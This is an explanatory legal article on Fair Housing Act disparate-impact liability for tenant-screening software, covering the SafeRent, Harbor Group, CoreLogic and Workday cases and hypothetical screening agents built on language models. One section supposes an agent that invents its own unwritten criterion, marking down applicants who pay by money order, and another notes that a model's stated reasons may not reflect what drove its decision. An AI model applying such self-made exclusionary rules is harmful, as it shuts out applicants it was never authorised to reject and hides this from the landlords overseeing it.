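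Congress partly addressed this problem for employment in 1991. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), the plaintiff must normally show that each challenged practice causes a disparate impact. But if the plaintiff can demonstrate that the elements of the employer's decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the process as one practice. The official legislative history gives the example of height and weight requirements that an employer uses together to measure strength.

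The Fair Housing Act has no such passage, and whether the exception applies in housing is unsettled. When it explained its 2013 rule, HUD suggested that housing plaintiffs might likewise challenge a whole process when its elements cannot be separated. A court could agree, since judges often interpret the Act by analogy with employment law. It could instead reason that Congress knew how to write this exception and left it out of the housing statute.

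The employment standard is itself in dispute. In an opinion of June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the prevailing reading of Title VII's disparate-impact rules exceeds federal power, and proposed what it considered the minimum changes needed. This account comes from Morenoff (2026), who admires the opinion's constitutional reasoning. The office's opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind courts.

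Under employment law, an employer also cannot defend a selection step that has a disparate impact by pointing to a balanced overall result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court still allowed Black candidates who had failed the exam to challenge it. If courts apply this rule to housing, a landlord whose chatbot disproportionately turns away one group at the enquiry stage could not defend it by pointing to balanced numbers among the people who sign leases.

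### Louis v. SafeRent

The best-known case about a screening algorithm shows how a plaintiff can name a practice without knowing how it works. On May 25, 2022, Mary Louis, Monica Douglas and the Community Action Agency of Somerville, a nonprofit that helps low-income renters, sued SafeRent Solutions in federal court in Massachusetts. SafeRent is the new name of the company that sold CrimSAFE, but this case was about a different product, the SafeRent Score. Louis also sued Metropolitan Management Group, the property manager that had rejected her.

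Louis and Douglas are the two Black women whose scores fell below their landlords' minimums. Both had housing vouchers, which are public subsidies that a housing agency pays directly to the landlord. Louis, 54, had a voucher that covered about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan wrote to her that its screening service had "denied" her tenancy. When she offered references, it replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She ended up renting an apartment in a high-crime area for $200 a month more. Douglas, 65, whose voucher covered about 57% of her rent, appealed with the help of a housing group, and her landlord accepted her.

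The score runs from 200 to 800 and is meant to predict how well an applicant will perform on a lease. According to the complaint, SafeRent calculated it from credit history, bankruptcy records, past-due accounts, payment performance and eviction history, but did not disclose how much each counted. A landlord chose a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated scores and could not change the formula. SafeRent then returned a decision to accept, decline or accept with conditions.

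The score did not account for vouchers. According to Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, housing authorities pay an average of more than 73% of voucher holders' rent. An old credit card debt is weak evidence of whether a housing authority will pay. The plaintiffs argued that the score therefore penalized people for a risk that landlords mostly did not bear. Whether the score predicted unpaid rent among voucher holders is a question for step two, and no court decided it.

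To show a racial effect, the plaintiffs used national credit figures from October 2021. The median credit score was 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers. About 18% of white consumers had subprime scores, compared with 45% of Black consumers. The plaintiffs had no figures on how many people from each group SafeRent's customers had rejected.

SafeRent's main defense was that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because it was not a landlord and had no authority to make housing decisions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* (2023) records that the federal government filed a statement in January 2023 arguing that the Act does cover companies that provide residential screening services.

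In her July 26 *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Kelley (2023) let the housing discrimination claims proceed against both companies. She observed that the relevant parts of the Act prohibit certain acts and do not limit liability to people who "make housing decisions". The plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent had sole control over the scores and effectively controlled who got an apartment. She dismissed only the claims under the state's consumer protection law, because the plaintiffs had not alleged conduct bad enough to count as unfair.

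Kelley required the plaintiffs to allege a specific and actionable policy, a disparate impact, and facts suggesting that the policy caused the impact. She accepted "provision and use of the SafeRent Score" as the policy. The defendants objected that credit history was only one part of the formula and that something else might explain any disparity. Kelley replied that most of the other inputs also reflected an applicant's finances, and that the plaintiffs could not plead weights that SafeRent kept secret. She declined to penalize them for this "informational disadvantage".

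Kelley was also willing to infer the disparity, although Metropolitan complained that national credit data "say nothing about the actual people who applied to rent" at its properties. She reasoned that if low credit scores lead to rejections, and Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely to have them, a policy that relies on credit will predictably exclude more of those applicants. In her view, the defendants had chosen to rely on these inequalities, so they were not blameless just because the inequalities were older than the score.

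The ruling helps plaintiffs, but it came at a stage when judges must assume that the factual allegations are true. Kelley deferred the question of whether credit history or another input drove any disparity. The CrimSAFE plaintiffs had also survived a motion to dismiss, but they lost at trial because they could not prove that the vendor made housing unavailable. Whether a vendor proximately caused a denial is a separate question from whether its score is a policy.

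### The SafeRent settlement

SafeRent settled before trial. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) capped its payments at $2.275 million. It allocated $1.175 million to rejected applicants, administrative costs and awards to Louis and Douglas, and up to $1.1 million to the plaintiffs' lawyers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, the court awarded the lawyers the full $1.1 million and gave Louis and Douglas $10,000 each.

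The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying the Classes for Settlement Purposes* (2024) defined two groups who could claim money. The first is voucher holders in Massachusetts who lost housing because of their SafeRent Score. The second is limited to Black and Hispanic voucher holders but covers a period that starts a year earlier. Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers are in neither group, although the complaint alleged that the score harmed them too. In effect, the settlement addressed a narrower practice than the complaint did, the use of the score on people with vouchers.

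SafeRent also agreed to change its products for five years, starting no later than a year after it signed. Customers who use its "affordable" model get no score and no recommendation to accept or decline, only the underlying information. Customers who use its "market" or "no-credit" model get a score only if they certify that the applicant does not currently receive a voucher for the rental. SafeRent must also train landlords in the difference between the models.

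SafeRent may use its own revised model to score voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or a similar organization that both sides choose, has found the model valid for voucher holders. A score from another company needs validation by an organization acceptable to both sides. The conditions on scoring do not define "valid." A score could predict missed rent fairly well among voucher holders and still lead to far more rejections of Black applicants than white applicants, so a validator would have to decide whether to examine both predictive accuracy and racial disparity.

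The agreement leaves some ways around these limits. SafeRent may still pass on an ordinary credit score from a third party, such as a FICO score, if it names the source. A landlord could therefore keep rejecting voucher holders for the same poor credit. SafeRent also does not have to check whether an applicant has a voucher once the landlord has certified that the applicant does not.

A settlement does not decide questions of law, so a developer can read the SafeRent terms as a sign of what plaintiffs may demand, but not as a legal standard for testing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024), signed on November 20, found the terms fair, reasonable and adequate for the people they covered. It did not find that the score was discriminatory, and it barred anyone from using the agreement as evidence that SafeRent was liable. SafeRent told Fortune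 (2024) that it still believed its scores complied with the law and that litigation was "time-consuming and expensive".

### Open Communities v. Harbor Group Management

In an Illinois case, the alleged policy appeared in an automated leasing assistant's message to a prospective renter. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a housing voucher, tried to rent an apartment in Wheeling, near Chicago, from Harbor Group, a national apartment manager. The assistant on Harbor's website replied that the voucher would not be accepted. She complained to Open Communities, a local fair housing nonprofit, which investigated for more than six months and, on September 25, 2023, sued Harbor and PERQ, the software's supplier.

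Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) described the assistant as "preprogrammed conversational artificial intelligence" that detected voucher holders and told them of a blanket ban on vouchers. The investigation found over 100 automated replies turning away people who asked about vouchers, according to WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers*. Carey (2023), in *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination*, quoted the complaint's allegation that the companies intentionally used the system to communicate a "no Section 8" policy, a reference to the federal voucher program.

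Illinois law forbids landlords to discriminate by source of income, but the Fair Housing Act does not mention source of income. The federal claim therefore depended on the racial effect of the ban on vouchers. Open Communities said that Black people held 78% of vouchers in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area. These figures describe voucher holders, not people who contacted Harbor, but they make it clear that the ban would disproportionately exclude Black renters.

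The parties settled within four months. Law360's *Harbor Group International* lists a consent decree (a settlement entered as a court order) dated January 23, 2024. The court dismissed the claims but kept the power to enforce the decree. According to Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement*, Harbor agreed not to reject voucher holders solely because of their source of income, and to report its voucher applications and denials in eight states for two years. PERQ agreed not to supply its clients with automated replies that violate the Act by denying housing to voucher holders. The defendants admitted nothing, and Open Communities (2024) said the financial terms were confidential. This settlement does not decide a point of law either.

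The practice was unusually easy for the plaintiffs to identify because the assistant repeatedly gave voucher holders the same written refusal. *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk*, an article by the law firm Spencer Fane, warns landlords that one fault in a chatbot can quickly affect many people and leave a written record each time, and that anyone can test a chatbot remotely and anonymously. Outsiders get much less evidence from an agent that reads applications and returns only a decision.

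### What the practice is in an agent

Courts developed these rules for exams, cutoffs, scores and supervisors' decisions, so we can only infer how they apply to an agent built on a language model. A plaintiff could describe the practice at several levels, and a tester with access to the agent can examine each by changing one part of the agent and rerunning the same applications.

| Part | How a plaintiff might name the practice | How a tester could isolate it |
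|---|---|---|
| Model version | Using this model to judge applicants | Substitute another model |
| Instructions | Telling the agent to prefer "steady" income | Reword or remove the sentence |
| Landlord's criteria | Requiring income of three times the rent | Change the figure |
| Tools and records | Letting the agent search eviction filings | Block the search |
| Threshold | Rejecting everyone the agent rates below 70 | Apply other cutoffs to the same ratings |
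| Whole agent | Using the agent, as set up, to choose tenants | Compare it with the landlord's previous method |

At the start of a lawsuit, the plaintiff would probably identify the whole agent as the challenged practice. Kelley's ruling supports this because she accepted the use of a score as the policy without knowing its weights. A rejected applicant usually has no better information. GAO found that renters may struggle to understand algorithmic decisions and that property owners may struggle to explain them.

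Once the plaintiff has access to the agent's records, the landlord can demand that the plaintiff identify the challenged practice more specifically. A developer can rerun an agent without the eviction search, whereas nobody can rerun a hiring committee without one member's opinion. A court might therefore decide that the agent's parts are capable of separation and expect the plaintiff to separate them.

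Changing one component at a time would work best for the threshold, the criteria and the records, and less well for the judgment the model makes when it reads a whole file. If a tester blocks the eviction search, the model may put more weight on credit history, and the selection rates may hardly change. That result would not prove that eviction records were harmless when the agent used them. A plaintiff would then have a good argument for treating the model and its records as one practice, provided that the employment-law exception applies to housing.

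### An agent that gives different answers to the same file

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent may accept a file on one run and reject it on the next. If it accepts a particular file 70% of the time, two runs will give different results 42% of the time. A landlord might argue that such an agent has no policy, only a series of one-time decisions.

The argument is weak because a landlord who chose tenants by lottery would have a policy, even though nobody could predict the winners. Likewise, an agent's policy can be the chance it gives each kind of applicant. This is an inference, but it fits the Supreme Court's distinction between a single choice and a method someone will use repeatedly.

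Randomness does not make the agent neutral either. Suppose it accepts 95% of applicants with a long credit history and 60% of those with a short one. If 10% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants have short histories, it will accept 91.5% of the white applicants and 81% of the Black applicants. Each rejection of someone with a short history could look like bad luck, but the 10.5-point gap comes from how the agent treats short credit histories, and the plaintiff could name that treatment as the practice.

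How staff use the agent also matters. If they rerun it whenever a rejection surprises them, the reruns are part of how the landlord chooses tenants. A test that runs each file only once would miss their effect.

### An agent whose model changes mid-year

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply in each half of the year. From January to June, the agent accepts 60 white and 40 Black applicants. In July the vendor installs a new model, and the agent then accepts 60 white and 56 Black applicants. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 4, but the figures for the whole year show a gap of 12, which is not the gap for either model.

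The landlord would want to treat the models as two practices and defend the current one. A plaintiff rejected in March would also want to separate them, because the first model's figures are worse. A plaintiff rejected in September would prefer to challenge the landlord's continuing use of the vendor's agent and rely on the whole year's figures. Courts would probably let the March applicant seek damages for the earlier model, since dropping a practice does not undo the rejections it caused.

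It is less clear whether an update ends a practice for the Act's two-year deadline, which can run from when a discriminatory practice ends. A plaintiff could argue that the practice continued if the landlord's instructions and criteria stayed the same, while the landlord could argue that it stopped in July if the vendor replaced the model and selection rates changed sharply. Both sides would need a record of which version decided each application.

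The parties in SafeRent avoided this difficulty by contract. The limits on SafeRent's existing models also cover any "comparable" model the company creates later, so it cannot escape them by releasing a new version. Without such a clause, a court would have to decide how much a model can change before it becomes a different practice.

### An agent that invents its own criterion

An agent told to look for a good rental record might start marking down applicants who pay rent by money order, even though neither the landlord nor the vendor wrote that rule. If Black or immigrant applicants use money orders more often, the rule could exclude them disproportionately.

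The money-order rule's lack of an author should not protect the landlord. Disparate impact does not depend on intent, and *Watson* allows challenges to unwritten standards. A court would therefore probably treat the rule as a policy if the agent applied it regularly. This is an inference, because the agent's rule, unlike a supervisor's unwritten standard, does not belong to a person whom the plaintiff can question.

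Regularity is harder to prove. If the agent mentions money orders in one rejection out of a thousand, the landlord can call it a one-time decision. The agent's stated reasons are poor evidence, since a language model's explanation may not match what changed its answer. A better test is to take several hundred files, change only the method of payment and compare the decisions. If acceptances fall from 70% to 55% when a money order replaces a bank transfer, the tester has found a specific practice that a plaintiff could name.

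Before release, a developer can test for a rule about money orders only after thinking of it. Reading the agent's reasons and comparing accepted and rejected files that look alike on the landlord's stated criteria can both suggest rules to test. Neither method will find every rule the agent might develop, so the developer still needs to measure selection rates for the agent as a whole.

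## Whether the landlord or the software caused the denial

A plaintiff who has identified the practice that excluded them must also show that the company they are suing caused the exclusion. A landlord who buys screening software can blame the software for a denial, while the vendor can blame the landlord. The leading decision on this question is *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), the CrimSAFE case, from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. CoreLogic, the vendor, won largely because its software applied criteria that the landlord had chosen and left the final decision to the landlord. A screening agent may apply criteria the landlord did not choose and make the final decision itself.

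### The rejection of Mikhail Arroyo

In July 2015, Mikhail Arroyo had an accident that left him with a brain injury, unable to walk or talk. By the following April he was ready to leave his nursing home. His mother Carmen, who had legal authority to act for him, lived at ArtSpace, a complex in Windham, Connecticut, and asked to move into a two-bedroom apartment there with him. WinnResidential, the national company that managed the complex, had to screen him first.

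On April 26, 2016, the on-site manager entered the details of Carmen Arroyo's son into CrimSAFE. The report came back marked "Record(s) Found", with instructions to verify that the records applied to him and to follow the building's own screening policies. The manager could not see the records. WinnResidential hid them from on-site staff because it feared that leasing commissions might influence their decisions. She told Arroyo that her son could not move in and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

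The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from the year before the accident. Carmen Arroyo learned this only in December, and by April 2017 she had got the charge withdrawn. WinnResidential accepted her son that June, after he had waited 14 months. A state commission had held a hearing on her discrimination complaint ten days earlier, and WinnResidential later paid $50,000 to settle the matter.

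WinnResidential gave conflicting accounts of who made the decision. It told the commission that it did not know the facts behind the record and relied on its vendor's results to make its decisions. But the rejection letter it had prepared, which never reached the family, said that CoreLogic did not make the decision.

### Two rulings by the same district judge

Carmen Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in April 2018. They argued that rejecting people over criminal records disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic applicants, and that CoreLogic shared responsibility because its product did the screening.

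In 2020, Judge Vanessa Bryant refused to decide the claim without a trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, later filed in support of the plaintiffs, summarizes her reasons. She held that a reasonable factfinder could conclude that CoreLogic was a proximate cause of the denial, meaning that its conduct was linked to the harm directly enough to make it liable. CrimSAFE let landlords disqualify people who had faced charges but no conviction. It also grouped some traffic accidents with vandalism, so a landlord who wanted to exclude vandals had to exclude those drivers too. CoreLogic conceded that such accidents were irrelevant to whether someone would be a suitable tenant.

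In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2023), Judge Bryant of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut ruled for CoreLogic after a ten-day trial. She found that the landlord controlled the process and that CoreLogic's connection to the outcome was only "tenuous", so she concluded that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic. She therefore never ruled on the statistics, and whether screening with CrimSAFE had a disparate impact remains undecided.

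The evidence was less one-sided than the result. In a 2015 sales document, CoreLogic promised that an "accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff". In its training slides, it warned that landlords who failed to set their criteria would get "high declines". When landlords asked how far back to search, account managers told them what other customers had chosen, but stressed that the choice was the landlords'. A regional manager at WinnResidential testified that he believed CrimSAFE decided who qualified.

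Bryant did not find the regional manager credible and preferred the testimony of a more senior executive. She also gave more weight to CoreLogic's newer materials, which mostly avoided the word "decline". There was also evidence that the filter helped some applicants. For the same pool of people, CoreLogic's unfiltered product reported criminal records for 14%, while CrimSAFE reported them for 6%.

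### The Second Circuit's reasoning

On February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit upheld Bryant's ruling on race and national origin but corrected her reasoning. It held that the Fair Housing Act does not exclude any class of defendant, and noted that courts have applied the Act to banks, local governments, real estate agents and insurers. The holding is close to Kelley's view in the SafeRent case.

The judges said Bryant should have started with step one of the burden-shifting test. As part of the prima facie case, Arroyo had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that CoreLogic caused the denial.

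The court took its causation standard from *Bank of America Corp. v. City of Miami* (2017). Miami had sued banks, alleging that their discriminatory mortgages led to foreclosures and reduced the city's tax revenue. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the city had to show a direct relation between the lending and its injury, and that foreseeable losses were not enough. Under what the Second Circuit calls the first-step rule, a defendant is liable only for harm that occurs at the first step after its conduct.

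In Arroyo's case, the court reasoned, the first thing to follow CoreLogic's supply of the software was a series of decisions by WinnResidential. The landlord wrote its own screening policies and then made five further choices:

1. which criminal records CrimSAFE would look for, and how far back
2. which employees could see the full records
3. what message appeared in the report and in any rejection letter
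4. whether a match led to further investigation, and whether to send a letter
5. whether to approve the application.

Some of these choices came before the search and some after. The earlier ones mattered because they made the policy WinnResidential's own. Only the later ones came between CoreLogic's report and the denial, and in Arroyo's case they hardly amounted to a review, since the manager saw that there was a record and turned him down. The court blamed WinnResidential for this because it had hidden the records and its manager had ignored the instruction to verify them.

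The Second Circuit also used the first-step rule somewhat differently from how it was used in the Miami case, where Miami was a distant victim of the banks' lending. Arroyo was the person who lost the apartment, and the court used the rule to count the decisions by others that came between the defendant and the victim. That is reasonable, since another party's free choice is a traditional ground for cutting off liability, but it makes the result depend on how free the choice was.

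Appeals judges treat proximate cause as a question of fact and overturn a trial judge's finding only for clear error. Another trial judge could find that a vendor was a direct cause of the denial if evidence showed that landlords almost always followed its product's output.

### The case for holding the vendor liable

The Connecticut Fair Housing Center's *Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (2023) argues that a vendor makes housing unavailable if it foreseeably and directly makes housing harder to obtain. An applicant with a clean CrimSAFE report passed the criminal check automatically, while anyone else had to persuade the landlord to make an exception. Landlords also paid more for CrimSAFE than for the unfiltered product, which suggested that they intended to rely on its conclusions.

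The Second Circuit replied that many people do things that make housing harder to obtain, and that the Act does not make them all liable. That is a good answer to the broad standard, since an employer who fires someone also makes it harder for them to rent. It is a weaker answer to the plaintiffs' narrower point that an adverse report created a presumption against the applicant when the landlord was deciding.

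The plaintiffs also argued that CoreLogic could have prevented unfair denials by refusing to report old records or charges that had not led to a conviction. The court noted that federal law allows companies to report such records, including charges less than seven years old. It held that making a vendor liable for reporting them would extend liability far beyond the first step in the causal chain.

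In November 2023, the Department of Justice, writing with lawyers from HUD, compared screening companies to insurers. In *NAACP v. American Family Mutual Insurance Co.* (1992), the Seventh Circuit held that an insurer can make housing unavailable by refusing to cover a home, because lenders will not finance an uninsured one. The insurer can still be responsible even though the lender could drop that requirement. The department argued that a favorable background check had become a similar prerequisite for renting.

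The comparison to an insurer is imperfect for CrimSAFE, because an insurer that refuses to cover a house applies its own standards, while CoreLogic applied WinnResidential's. The comparison works better for a vendor that devises its own score, and better still for one whose AI agent determines what makes a good tenant.

The department also suggested that courts examine how often the landlord departed from the product's recommendations, how other landlords used the product, and how the vendor marketed it. It considered the landlord's control over the final decision relevant but not conclusive. The Second Circuit put much more weight on that control, but a plaintiff could still use the evidence the department listed to show that a landlord exercised no real judgment.

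### Why the cat's paw argument failed

Arroyo's last argument relied on the "cat's paw" theory of liability. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a biased supervisor's reports led an executive to fire an employee. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable even though the supervisor did not make the final decision. Arroyo argued that CoreLogic's report had influenced WinnResidential in a similar way.

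The Second Circuit held that the theory applies only when the decision-maker acts as a "mere conduit" for someone else. CoreLogic had supplied accurate information that met WinnResidential's criteria and had disclaimed any suggestion about what to do with it. Even if the screening policies had an unlawful disparate impact, they "did not originate with CoreLogic".

The on-site manager acted much like a conduit, but the policy she passed on was her employer's. With a screening agent, the policy may come from the vendor. For example, a landlord might ask for "reliable" tenants, and the vendor's agent might treat gaps in employment as a sign of unreliability. Staff who routinely pass on its rejections would then be conduits for a standard the landlord never wrote. A plaintiff would still have to adapt a theory about biased intent to a claim that does not require intent. But the Second Circuit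 considered whether WinnResidential was a conduit for CoreLogic's *policies*, which leaves room for the argument.

### The dispute over "robust causality"

The Supreme Court referred to a "robust causality requirement" in *Inclusive Communities*, and the federal appeals courts disagree about how much that phrase adds. The Fifth Circuit read it strictly in the Dallas voucher case. The Ninth Circuit, in *Southwest Fair Housing Council v. Maricopa Domestic Water Improvement District* (2021), required proof that the challenged policy, rather than another factor, caused the disproportionate effect. The Eighth and Eleventh Circuits have also stressed the phrase.

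The Second Circuit gives the phrase less weight. In *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant Mortgage Co.* (2025), it declined to read the phrase as a new rule that judges must include in jury instructions, though it agreed that defendants are not liable for racial disparities they did not cause. In the CoreLogic case, it noted the disagreement in a footnote but did not resolve it, because its precedents required a direct relation either way.

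Robust causality concerns the link between a policy and the difference in selection rates, while the first-step rule concerns the link between a defendant and a denial, so a claim can satisfy one and fail the other. Suppose a landlord's income rule, applied alone, would accept 70 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants. An agent applies that rule, adds its own judgment about each file, and accepts 66 white applicants and 45 Black applicants. The agent issues every denial itself, but its judgment widens the gap in selection rates by only one point, from 20 to 21. A vendor could use that test result to argue that the landlord's rule caused the disparity.

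### The advocacy group's lack of standing

The court also dismissed the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's claim because the group lacked standing, the personal stake that a plaintiff needs to sue in federal court. The group had spent money investigating CoreLogic, helping applicants and revising its public training, but the Supreme Court had held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organization cannot gain standing by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

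The Center relied on *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), which allowed a fair housing group to sue over a landlord's false statements about vacancies. The Second Circuit distinguished that case because the false statements had disrupted the group's counseling and referral service, while the judges saw the Center's work as advocacy and education. Five months after oral argument, the Center asked to withdraw its claims, but the court refused and ruled against it.

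The ruling narrowed the case, because the Center had brought the claim about Black applicants and the Arroyos are Latino. It also means that an outside group in New York that pays to audit a screening agent and finds a large disparity could not sue based on that expense. The group would need a rejected applicant as a plaintiff, or evidence that the agent had disrupted a service the group provides.

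### A filter, a score and an agent

No appeals court seems to have ruled on an AI agent that rejects tenants, so we can only infer how the CoreLogic decision would apply to one. The three kinds of product differ mainly in who wrote the standard and what happens between the software's output and the denial.

| Product | Who sets the standard | Between output and denial | Is the vendor a direct cause? |
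|---|---|---|---|
| Filter set by the landlord | Landlord | Landlord reviews the match and decides | Probably not |
| Vendor's score with a recommended cutoff | Vendor, though the landlord can change the cutoff | Landlord follows or rejects the recommendation | Depends on how independently the landlord decides |
| Agent that issues the denial | Landlord's criteria, as the vendor's agent interprets them | Nothing | Probably, where the agent's own judgment led to the denial |

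A filter's greatest risk to the vendor comes from options that the landlord cannot change. If a landlord can exclude vandals only by also excluding certain drivers, the landlord has not really chosen to exclude the drivers. Even then, the vendor has a good defense if the landlord can read the record and approve the applicant.

When the software produces a score, the vendor devises the formula and suggests a cutoff. The landlord is still making an independent decision if it reads the files close to the cutoff and often disagrees with the score, but not if it tells applicants that it cannot override the result, as Mary Louis's property manager did in the SafeRent case.

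When an agent sends the denial itself, the harm follows directly from the agent's action. The vendor can still argue that the landlord chose to use the agent and wrote its criteria. That argument is strong when the agent only applies a fixed rule, such as requiring income of three times the rent. It is much weaker when the agent rejects someone because it classifies a reference letter as unreliable. The same vendor could therefore be a direct cause of one applicant's denial but not of another's.

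The case against a vendor would be stronger if the landlord's instructions were vague, the vendor supplied the defaults, the landlord could not see the file or the reasons, or the vendor advertised that its agent would make the decision. The company that built the underlying language model would usually be harder to hold liable. The agent's vendor chooses the model, writes its instructions and connects it to records, so at least one other company's decisions come between the model's developer and the applicant.

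### When a right to override protects the vendor

A vendor might try to avoid liability by giving the landlord a chance to cancel each rejection. CrimSAFE had an option to email rejection letters automatically after a delay, during which the landlord could stop them. WinnResidential used the option for a time, though not at ArtSpace. Bryant accepted that landlords should have understood the delay as time to make their own assessment. By the same reasoning, the vendor of a screening agent could cite a 24-hour cancellation period in its defense even if no landlord ever used it.

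The vendor's position would be strongest if the landlord had the full file, enough time to review it and clear instructions for doing so. A court following the CoreLogic decision might then hold the landlord responsible for not reviewing the file. If the landlord sees only the word "reject", or has to ask the vendor to reverse each decision, the landlord's right to override the software has little practical effect.

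The override rate alone does not show whether staff are really reviewing the agent's recommendations. If the agent recommends 300 rejections and staff reverse three, they may be following it blindly, or they may have read all 300 files and agreed with 297. A developer can test this before release by giving staff some rejections with obvious errors, such as an eviction record with someone else's date of birth. If staff let 19 out of 20 such rejections stand, the review offers applicants little protection, and a plaintiff could use the result to argue that staff merely pass along the agent's decisions.

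Staff overrides can also add to a disparity. Suppose an agent recommends accepting 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. Staff then reverse 12 of the white applicants' rejections but only three of the Black applicants'. The final selection rates are 72% and 43%, which widens the gap from 20 points to 29. The landlord's staff added those nine points, and testing the agent alone would not detect them.

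### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor as agent

A hiring case in California offers another theory of vendor liability. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications, alleging that its AI tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for 80 to 100 jobs since 2018, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025).

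Workday was not the employer that turned Mobley down, but federal employment statutes cover both employers and their agents, in the legal sense of people or companies that act on their behalf. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that she wanted to avoid a loophole in liability and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the agent theory.

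Housing plaintiffs do not need the theory to bring a vendor within the statute, because the Fair Housing Act does not exclude any class of defendant. They could still use the same kind of evidence, since proof that a landlord had handed over the job of rejecting applicants would also tend to show that no independent decision came between the software and the denial. CoreLogic's contract stated that neither company was the other's agent. That helped CoreLogic at trial, but courts also look at how the parties behave.

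If the vendor counts as the landlord's agent, the applicant could still sue the landlord as well as the vendor. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the ordinary rules of vicarious liability apply under the Fair Housing Act, so a landlord can be liable for what its agents do within their authority.

In May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed Mobley to notify other older applicants so they could join his age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she found he had sufficiently alleged a unified policy of using Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". According to Mealey's, she also held that the AI's rankings could amount to a hiring recommendation. That holding could matter to housing vendors that sell scores.

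In June 2026, Lin let the plaintiffs keep their claims under California law, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether federal age-discrimination law allows job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. But Law360 reported on June 1 that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it. Vendors may take this as a reason to run tests through their lawyers, but a company generally cannot keep a test secret and also rely on it in its defense.

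On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to deny class certification and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings, whose arguments resemble CoreLogic's. Workday said that each employer turns on and configures the tools and that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. It also said that applicants described the same outcomes from the 112 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations that had enabled a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

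Lin has set a hearing on both requests for March 9, 2027. She has not decided whether Workday was in fact anyone's agent or whether its tools discriminated. The agency theory has survived a motion to dismiss, while CoreLogic won after a trial, so the two cases do not yet conflict.

### Who should test, and on which settings

The landlord has the clearest reason to test because it is the one refusing to rent, so it cannot argue that its conduct was only a distant cause of the denial. WinnResidential's contract also made it solely responsible for using CoreLogic's reports lawfully. A landlord who signs similar terms for an AI agent should ask for the right to test it, because otherwise the landlord would be responsible for decisions it cannot examine.

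A vendor has more reason to test the more its agent interprets vague criteria or issues denials without review, because the vendor is then more likely to be a direct cause of the denial. A vendor that sells nationally should not rely too heavily on the CoreLogic decision, since it binds federal courts only in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, and the judge in the SafeRent case let similar claims proceed.

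The decision gives vendors an incentive to leave every setting to the landlord, because doing so gives them a better defense than setting the screening policy themselves, even if their own policy would exclude fewer people. Yet the vendor is usually better placed than the landlord to test, because it can compare versions of the model and see how many landlords use it. CoreLogic met WinnResidential's executives every quarter to review screening data. At one meeting, it reported that 762 searches in 2018, covering 2.2% of applicants, had found disqualifying records. The trial findings do not mention any breakdown by race.

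A vendor cannot test every possible setup. CrimSAFE had 36 types of offense and four kinds of record, so a landlord had 144 lookback periods to set. An agent that accepts written instructions has no fixed number of settings. The vendor can test its defaults and a range of common instructions, but someone also has to test the exact criteria, records and staff procedures that each landlord will use.

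Suppose a vendor tests an agent with its default instructions and finds a selection-rate gap of 8 points. One landlord tells the agent to require income of three times the rent from any lawful source, and the gap is 6 points. Another tells the agent to prefer applicants with "stable careers", and the gap is 18 points. A landlord who uses the second set of instructions but relies on the vendor's report will expect less than half the disparity that those instructions produce.

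## Measuring a disparity before anyone has been screened

Any disparity that a test finds before release is a forecast, but it can still be evidence because HUD's rule covers a practice that "actually or predictably results in" a disparate impact. The strength of that evidence depends on how many applications the developer runs through the agent and how closely they resemble the ones the landlord will receive.

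### What "predictably" lets someone prove

A plaintiff who relies on the word "predictably" must still show that the practice will affect some people, and that it will affect a protected group more than others. A disability claim in the CoreLogic case failed because no evidence showed that the practice would affect anyone besides Mikhail Arroyo.

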